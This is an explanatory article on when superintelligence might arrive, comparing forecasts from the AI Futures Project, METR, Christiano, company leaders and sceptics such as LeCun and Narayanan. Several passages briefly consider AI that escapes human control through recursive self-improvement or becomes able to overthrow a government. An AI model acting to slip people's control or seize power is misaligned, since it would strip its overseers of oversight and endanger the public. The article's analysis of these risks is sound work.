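# When superintelligence might arrive: why experts disagree, and the comparison with fusion power and flying cars

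## What is being forecast, and where the comparison with fusion and flying cars comes from

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to never, and they come from AI researchers, company heads, philosophers and professional forecasters. Some expect it within a few years because AI has improved so fast. Others reply that engineers also promised fusion power stations and flying cars, which people are still waiting for. Before judging between them, it helps to check what each forecast predicts, because it is often something other than superintelligence.

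### Superintelligence and AGI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a machine that only matches a strong human professional, and also a chess program, which beats everyone alive but at only one game.

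Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary so much that AGI has either arrived or is still some way off, depending on which one is used. The Indian Express explainer *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as systems that outperform humans on most tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, sets a higher bar. It equates AGI with "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already qualifies as AGI.

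Ord thinks the words are still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, but they can plan for it from the valley, and higher up they will all agree that they are above it.

Most published dates, including all those below, are for milestones short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, gave mid-2028 as his middle estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), an AI that can take over AI research from humans,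 would likely arrive during 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Among the longer forecasts that Ord collects, Ege Erdil, a researcher, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, gives 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does.

Some writers use "superintelligence" for less capable systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes of a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He means an AI that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, which the AI Futures Project would call a SAR or a TED-AI.

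A forecaster who starts from a date for AGI must also estimate how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. The argument for a short gap is that a machine of roughly human ability could design a better one, which could then do the same, with each round perhaps quicker than the last. Writers call this recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. The gap might be months if this process works well, or decades if it stalls because experiments are slow or each gain is harder than the one before.

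Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 on "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. They asked separately how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine's arrival, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, they were 5% and 50%.

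The dates 2040 and 2050 are poor summaries of what these people thought about superintelligence. The whole group's median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. Suppose one person held both median views and thought the 75% applied whenever the first milestone came. Her views would imply a 37.5% chance (0.5 × 0.75) that high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within thirty years, so by 2070 at the latest. Her full figure for superintelligence by 2070 would be higher, since high-level machine intelligence might also arrive after 2040 and superintelligence follow quickly. For the highly cited authors, whose median date was 2050, the same calculation gives 25% by 2080.

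Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have also estimated the time from AGI to superintelligence. In July 2025, their median answer to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) was about 30 months, but they gave a 25% probability to less than 8 months, 25% to more than ten years, and 12% to more than fifty years. By October 2025 the median was 32.8 months. Only 332 people had answered, compared with about 1,800 for the site's question about the first general AI system, where the median was June 2033. The 32.8 months can't be added to that date, because they run from a "weak" AGI, which is an easier milestone. The smaller number of forecasters fits Eli Lifland's complaint, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the step from AGI to vastly superhuman AI is at least as important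 to forecast as the date of AGI but gets far less attention.

### A forecast is a spread over years

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is usually a spread of probability over many years. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045, and a 90% chance by 2100. The year with the 50% chance, 2045, is her median date. A journalist who wants a headline will report only that she "predicts superintelligence in 2045".

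The year 2045 is the point that divides her probability in half. She assigns 40% probability to an arrival between 2030 and 2045, which is about 2.7% a year if she spreads it evenly. She assigns another 40% to the fifty-five years from then to 2100, or about 0.7% a year. So she is more than 97% confident that superintelligence will not arrive in 2045 itself. An arrival in 2036 or 2080 would be consistent with her forecast, and she leaves 10% for after 2100 or never.

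Now suppose 2045 comes and the event she forecast has not happened. Of the 50 points of probability that remain, 40 lie before 2100, so she should now give an 80% chance by that year. Her new median is the year that splits the remaining 50 points in two, which on the even spread is about 2079. Her median has moved 34 years later, although she has learned only that the event did not happen by 2045. To an outsider, this looks just like a promoter pushing back a deadline, but the outsider can tell the two apart by checking whether she published the whole spread in advance.

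Real forecasts have a spread much like hers, but more lopsided. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI from early 2026. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 90% chance by some date after 2050. Ord advises against using a single number here, because nearly everyone would take "4 years" to mean "between 3 and 5 years", while Kokotajlo thought the next year and the 2050s were both realistic possibilities.

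The press coverage of *AI 2027* supports his point. Several newspapers reported 2027 as a confident prediction and later reported that Kokotajlo had delayed it. According to the AI Futures Project, those reports mistakenly compared the year he had earlier considered most likely with his newer median. When the scenario came out in April 2025, his median for AGI was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

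In surveys, "median" can mean two things. Each respondent gives a personal median, the 50% date, and the surveyors then report the median of those dates, which is the middle one. This figure doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, the median 50% date was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people named years in the distant future. Seven respondents ticked "never" at the 50% mark, and 28 out of 170 did so at the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both the median and the mean because "never" can't be averaged.

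### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many timelines are also conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event on the assumption that something else holds. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their 2027 forecast.

To turn such a forecast into an overall one, we need to know how likely the condition is to fail and how likely the milestone is if it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows down, a 30% chance that companies or governments do slow down, and only a 10% chance of the milestone in that case. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. Treating the 50% as her overall forecast ignores the possibility of a slowdown.

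A pause is a real possibility in late 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause. If they got one and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, their forecast would not have failed, because it applies only if there is no pause. That condition is fair, but it makes the forecast harder to check.

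### The Future of Life Institute's two myths

The comparison with fusion and flying cars appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It criticizes people who claim to know whether or not superintelligence is coming.

The institute says one popular myth is that superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century. In response, it asks where the promised fusion power plants and flying cars are, and adds that AI has also been overhyped, including in the proposal that some of the field's founders wrote in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. The counter-myth is that superhuman AI will certainly *not* arrive this century. The institute responds that distinguished scientists have dismissed technologies too soon, as Ernest Rutherford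 did with nuclear energy and the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley did with interplanetary travel. To those who think superhuman AI is physically impossible, it answers that a brain is matter arranged to compute, and that no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. It cites surveys of AI researchers in which the leading experts disagree, and concludes that "we simply don't know".

In this argument, fusion plants and flying cars are only counterexamples to the idea that a promised technology is bound to arrive on time. Citing them to show that superintelligence is far away goes beyond the institute's argument, which also includes two examples of dismissals that proved wrong. The institute rejects only certainty, so a person can accept its whole argument whether they give superhuman AI a 90% or a 10% chance this century.

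Disagreement among experts shows that there is no consensus to defer to, but "we simply don't know" goes too far if it means that every date is equally likely. The institute's own example gives some indication of timing. It polled AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico, held on 2–5 January 2015 according to the programme (Future of Life Institute, *The Future of AI*, 2015). The median answer for human-level AI was 2045, though some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Each answer was the year by which the researcher thought human-level AI was 50% likely, so about half thought it at least as likely as not by 2045. The institute had begun by asking when machines would greatly supersede human intelligence, and applying the poll to that question also requires an assumption about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. The institute doesn't say how many researchers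 responded, and people who travel to a conference on the future of AI may not think like the rest of the field.

The institute lists as a myth that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away, and says that most of them on record guess at least decades. That description is no longer reliable, as the changes in Kokotajlo's own forecasts show. The AI Futures Project reconstructs his median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, then 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. It moved back to 2030 during 2025, before the sharp move of November 2026. That last move followed a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI was helping Anthropic to improve its models about twice as fast as before. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear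 a rogue superintelligence used to place the worst of it perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years. A few see danger sooner, including Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who thinks there is a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even in those circles.

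Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and an intelligence explosion to follow. People who expect to wait decades or longer can point to evidence from workplaces. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages far shorter tasks there than the influential forecasts imply. Ord thinks nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median for AI powerful enough to take over the world, but would not rule out its arrival within the next nine months.

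## The case for superintelligence within a few years

People who expect superintelligence within a few years think that AI needs to master only one field first, AI research. It would then improve itself recursively, and a company could speed this up by running many copies of its best AI researcher at once. The faster research would produce the other abilities of a superintelligence, from medicine to military planning, so AI would not have to learn each profession in turn.

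Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and he is not persuaded by lists of what AI can't do. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he wrote that AI had overcome one supposed limit after another over the previous ten years. He took two of the remaining limits seriously: AI systems learn little from experience once their training ends, and they need far more data than a person does. He saw some progress on both, but couldn't tell how much.

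### The AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025, he and his colleagues published a model that quantifies this argument. It simulates AI development many times under different assumptions, and its forecast for a milestone is the range of dates on which the simulations reach it, with how often each date occurs. Data support some of the assumptions, but the group admits that the rest are intuitive guesses, which visitors to its website can replace with their own.

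At the start of each run, AI companies use computing power, human labor and data to make their systems better at coding, until one becomes an automated coder, able to replace the whole programming staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and then adjusting it. The trend would slow if companies ran short of chips, electricity or investors, and speed up if AI accelerated its own development. It might also steepen because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches.

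Even with an automated coder, people still have to decide what to try. This takes what the AI Futures Project calls "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning the right lesson from them. In the model, an AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher once its taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long that takes depends on how much taste AI has when the automated coder arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The speedup could be disappointing, because a programmer who works a hundred times faster still has to wait for chips to run experiments on.

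From then on AI improves itself. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If the AI's improvement outpaces the growing difficulty, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even on the same chips, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, the acceleration dies out and further progress depends on getting more computing power. The simulations include both outcomes. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

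Along the way, the simulated AI matches the top human experts and becomes a TED-AI. To count as superintelligence, it must then be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. This is the weakest part of the model, because the simulation tracks skill at AI research and converts it into general ability by a method that the AI Futures Project itself calls very rough. An AI might be the best in the world at designing AI and still be a mediocre negotiator. It could presumably train a better negotiator, but training needs feedback, and it can take years to find out whether a negotiation went well.

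### METR's time horizon

METR measures the time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and to AI systems. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it. An AI usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the AI's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the AI's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI itself may finish them in minutes.

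Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach a year of work. AI could manage year-long tasks by about mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or by about mid-2030 if each takes seven.

Both rates have some support. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, over the whole record, but at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. The choice of rate matters much more than the starting point. If METR had overstated the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two, the projected date would slip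 by one doubling time, or four to seven months.

The calculation does start close to the limit of what METR could measure at the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR had added more open-ended tasks, and some that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

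A horizon of 40 hours is 5.6 doublings short of a work-year. At the new rate, those doublings would take 20 months from Astra's release in September 2026, which gives May 2028. At seven months per doubling, the date would be about the end of 2029. The May 2028 date is close to the mid-2028 date from February's figure, so the faster trend seems to have held through 2026, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates.

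An AI that could complete year-long tasks half the time would still not be a superintelligence, and might not even be an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said a huge weakness of their own method was that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer for software work that is cheap and easy to check, and a half to a third as long for tasks drawn at random from inside AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, agents working alone completed just under half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration*.

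METR's newest tests also bear on research taste. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation takes much the same skill as choosing a good experiment, so this counts against a superhuman AI researcher arriving very soon. However, in August Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, mentioned preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tasks had answers that could be checked, though, and AI has trouble with tasks that don't.

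### How the project's dates have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies slow down and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as one of many possible futures. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would adopt the particular goals they have in the story.

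The numerical forecasts were in appendices, and the group has revised them several times. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The milestones differ between rows, and an automated coder is an earlier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
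| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group's December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because the group had revised its model, and less because of new evidence from that year. The group had assumed that AI would speed up research a good deal before it could do all the coding, but now expected a smaller speedup in that period. Together with other changes to the model, this made the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later.

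In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

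In August the group, which had relied on the time horizon alone, added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the group prefers, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

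All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. He and his coauthors conceded that their existing views might have biased such choices, although they had tried to make them before looking at the results.

Three months later METR reported on the speedup at Anthropic. From its figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several new ways:

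- Continuing the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out gave late 2027.
- Continuing the speedups that workers themselves report gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

Most of the results start from figures collected at Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another. If METR misread the situation there, or if Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

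Critics say forecasts that shift by years within months are unreliable. Defenders reply that the group explains each change and that its dates have moved in both directions. Someone just defending a prophecy would not have moved the date from 2027 to the 2030s and then back again. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something important, and by a lot if the news is big enough.

This answers the charge of bad faith, but only part of the charge of unreliability. The December shift came mainly from a change in the model, so the earlier dates rested on what the group now considers a mistake. In August the group said it felt somewhat more confident, and by November a result had occurred to which its model had given less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. The 2027 date may turn out right, but the group was recently giving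 dates several years later and can't yet say exactly where it went wrong, so the date deserves a wider margin of error than any single edition of the forecast suggests.

Some people who broadly agree with the group are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the November shift was overdue, because the companies had been describing the speedup for months.

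### Paul Christiano and the company leaders

Paul Christiano, unlike most of these forecasters, has given odds for superintelligence itself. He once led safety research at OpenAI, later headed the US government's AI safety institute, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In an interview released on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance that, at the current pace, an AI far beyond human ability and powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year. The Japanese HeadTopics page *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* reports the figure. His forecast is notable because he used to be known for an essay arguing that AI's takeoff would be slow.

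He cites two developments. The first is that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of results in mathematics in about a month, an output he said would have made for a very productive decade. He thinks AI research could see a similar jump. The second is METR's report on Anthropic. The mathematical results are striking, but they are weaker evidence about research taste than they seem, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, and AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers.

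Other well-known researchers have moved in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 study gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, now works at METR. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had been expecting machines much smarter than people in about ten years. According to Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron*, he said after attending Christiano's lectures that he had heard it could happen in 18 months, and that the prospect frightened him.

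These are all serious people, but their views are not fully independent because they are largely reacting to the same evidence. Hinton took the 18-month figure from Christiano. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's report, and Cotra works for METR and is married to Christiano.

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. On 14 October 2026, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up Google's progress further over the next twelve months. Both remarks appear in *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist. In late November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according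 to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

These companies need enormous sums to build their data centers, and investors will pay more for a company that seems about to build superintelligence. Pichai was speaking on an earnings call. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. But Wang also warned that people could lose control of such machines and asked the whole industry to change course, neither of which seems likely to attract investors.

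Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR estimated 1.9 times after including models that the company had not yet released. The leaders' statements therefore deserve some weight, but nobody will ever be able to show that "arriving" or "treadmill" was wrong without a date or a level of ability to check against.

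In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that no other AI company seems to have an official timeline, and expresses doubt that Anthropic's will prove correct. It should be possible to check the forecast by the spring of 2027.

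## The case for decades or longer

People who say that superintelligence is decades away can mean different things. Some think nobody will be able to build it for a long time. Others think that even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy, because companies, workers and regulators adapt slowly. And some think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, isn't a coherent idea and so can't be given an arrival date.

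The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue mainly that current AI lacks something essential. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly and that the usual concept of superintelligence is confused, and their case doesn't depend on current AI being weak. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks AI is far less capable at real work than its test results suggest. Ege Erdil expects full automation around 2040 but doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion within three years.

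### What current AI may be missing

Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI was possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many commentators supposed, though he gave no year. He thought the field was stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled it for fifty years. He also noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as evidence that self-improving AI was remote.

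That example is out of date, since AI agents at OpenAI now complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But Brooks also warned against judging a machine as we would judge a person. When someone does one task well, we can usually guess what else they can do, and he thought such guesses fail with machines. OpenAI's own figures support him. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. This warning would lose its force if agents became about equally reliable at every kind of research work, but in 2026 their reliability still varied widely between tasks.

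LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different design. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks text leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by watching the world and acting in it. In his view, a system trained this way lacks a model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and the ability to plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

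Agents now complete long tasks, which counts against LeCun's point about planning, at least for work done on a computer. Robots are a better test of his point about the physical world. Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If language models or their close relatives end up controlling those robots, LeCun's case will be much weaker.

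Even if LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence could still be near, because someone might soon find the missing design, perhaps with a language model's help. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has taken over AI research, weaknesses such as its need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". To change their dates much, LeCun would have to convince both men that something is missing and that it is hard to find.

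### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will transform the economy over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns methods into products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Narayanan gives an example in slides of the same name. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. People then adopt the editor to make simple apps, and may eventually adapt so fully that everyone uses software made for them personally. Each stage has its own speed limit, so AI's abilities can jump without a jump in its effects. Narayanan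 told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that the effects will take "decades, not months or years" because so many things have to go right first.

This is a forecast about the economy, and a person can accept it and still expect superintelligence early. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives separate figures for capability and adoption. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI, but also even odds that it will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses those geniuses while offices are still adopting earlier models.

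Alexander bases his guess of ten years partly on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs. He thinks AI has so far spread faster than the computer did in nearly every way. That is some evidence against very slow adoption, though "decades" could still be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fast takeoff that could produce such a future, but they don't claim that AI will stop improving. The world they describe has AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They offer that world as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They have long distrusted such numbers, and an essay of theirs from 2024, listed in *At a glance*, argues that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. But without numbers we can't tell whether they give superintelligence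 by 2035 a 1% chance or a 30% chance, and those would call for very different preparations.

Their thesis is also hard to test with new models. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, many of them became interested in the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange, because their argument never depended on models being disappointing. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. A sudden change in what companies produce, soon after a change in what AI can do, would be much stronger evidence against it.

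In late September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI carries out, Narayanan wrote on Substack that he expects AI to change AI research much as it has changed software engineering. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but the companies still need engineers, they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. In his view, even if AI comes to do every research task that anyone can specify, people would still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, and they would limit the overall pace.

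He also says that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. His argument doesn't rely on AI's current weakness at creativity and judgment, which he accepts developers might soon overcome. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor wasn't surprised when METR's November tests found models falling short on open-ended tasks, and that he said much more work was needed to understand why.

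METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is the hardest result so far to reconcile with Narayanan's view. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase. If METR is right, automating tasks led to faster progress in at least one company, though Narayanan had warned against assuming it would. Still, a single doubling isn't the kind of break with the past that he rules out. A second doubling within a year would be much harder to fit into his view, especially if the company's spending on chips had not doubled as well.

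### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object that hopeful and fearful writers alike tend to treat AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own. Brooks had a related complaint. When he argued about AGI, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He considered this closer to faith than science, because nobody can refute a claim about a machine with no known limits.

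Both objections apply to some writing about superintelligence, but not to Bostrom's definition, which a tool with no goals of its own and definite limits could meet. Alexander offers a more concrete test, which is whether an AI given control of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in a single year. He gives a 25% chance that such an AI would take fifty years or more to arrive after AGI. Nothing in 2026 came close to passing this test, but it would be obvious if an AI did.

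We can say what superintelligence would be, so the useful disagreement is about whether anything could become that capable, and how fast. Narayanan argues that even an AI that improved itself would not necessarily become superintelligent, because the bottlenecks lie outside it. He still takes self-improvement seriously as a danger, because he thinks it could upset the balance that keeps people in control once the process runs without them. He thinks regulators should concentrate on it.

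### Naam's figures from real research work

Naam, usually an optimist about technology, has the most direct evidence that AI is further behind than it looks. OpenAI has published monthly figures on how often its coding agents complete research tasks of various lengths for its own staff. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used these data to calculate the longest tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. They were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for failures that might not be the agents' fault, such as those due to ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and broken tools.

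He then estimated what METR's tests would have led people to expect. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, because every five points on it have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. The estimate at OpenAI was about nine hours, 33 times the 16 minutes the agents actually managed. At Google it was about six hours, 41 times the actual 9 minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

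Even gaps this large wouldn't delay superintelligence by much if the length of real tasks that AI can complete were growing as fast as METR's trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. So Naam's claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. He finds that between June and October the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied, so the gap is widening.

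The same company's figures look much better for AI at lower success rates. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March figure for the shorter tasks. The length of task the agents could complete 30% of the time more than doubled in those seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

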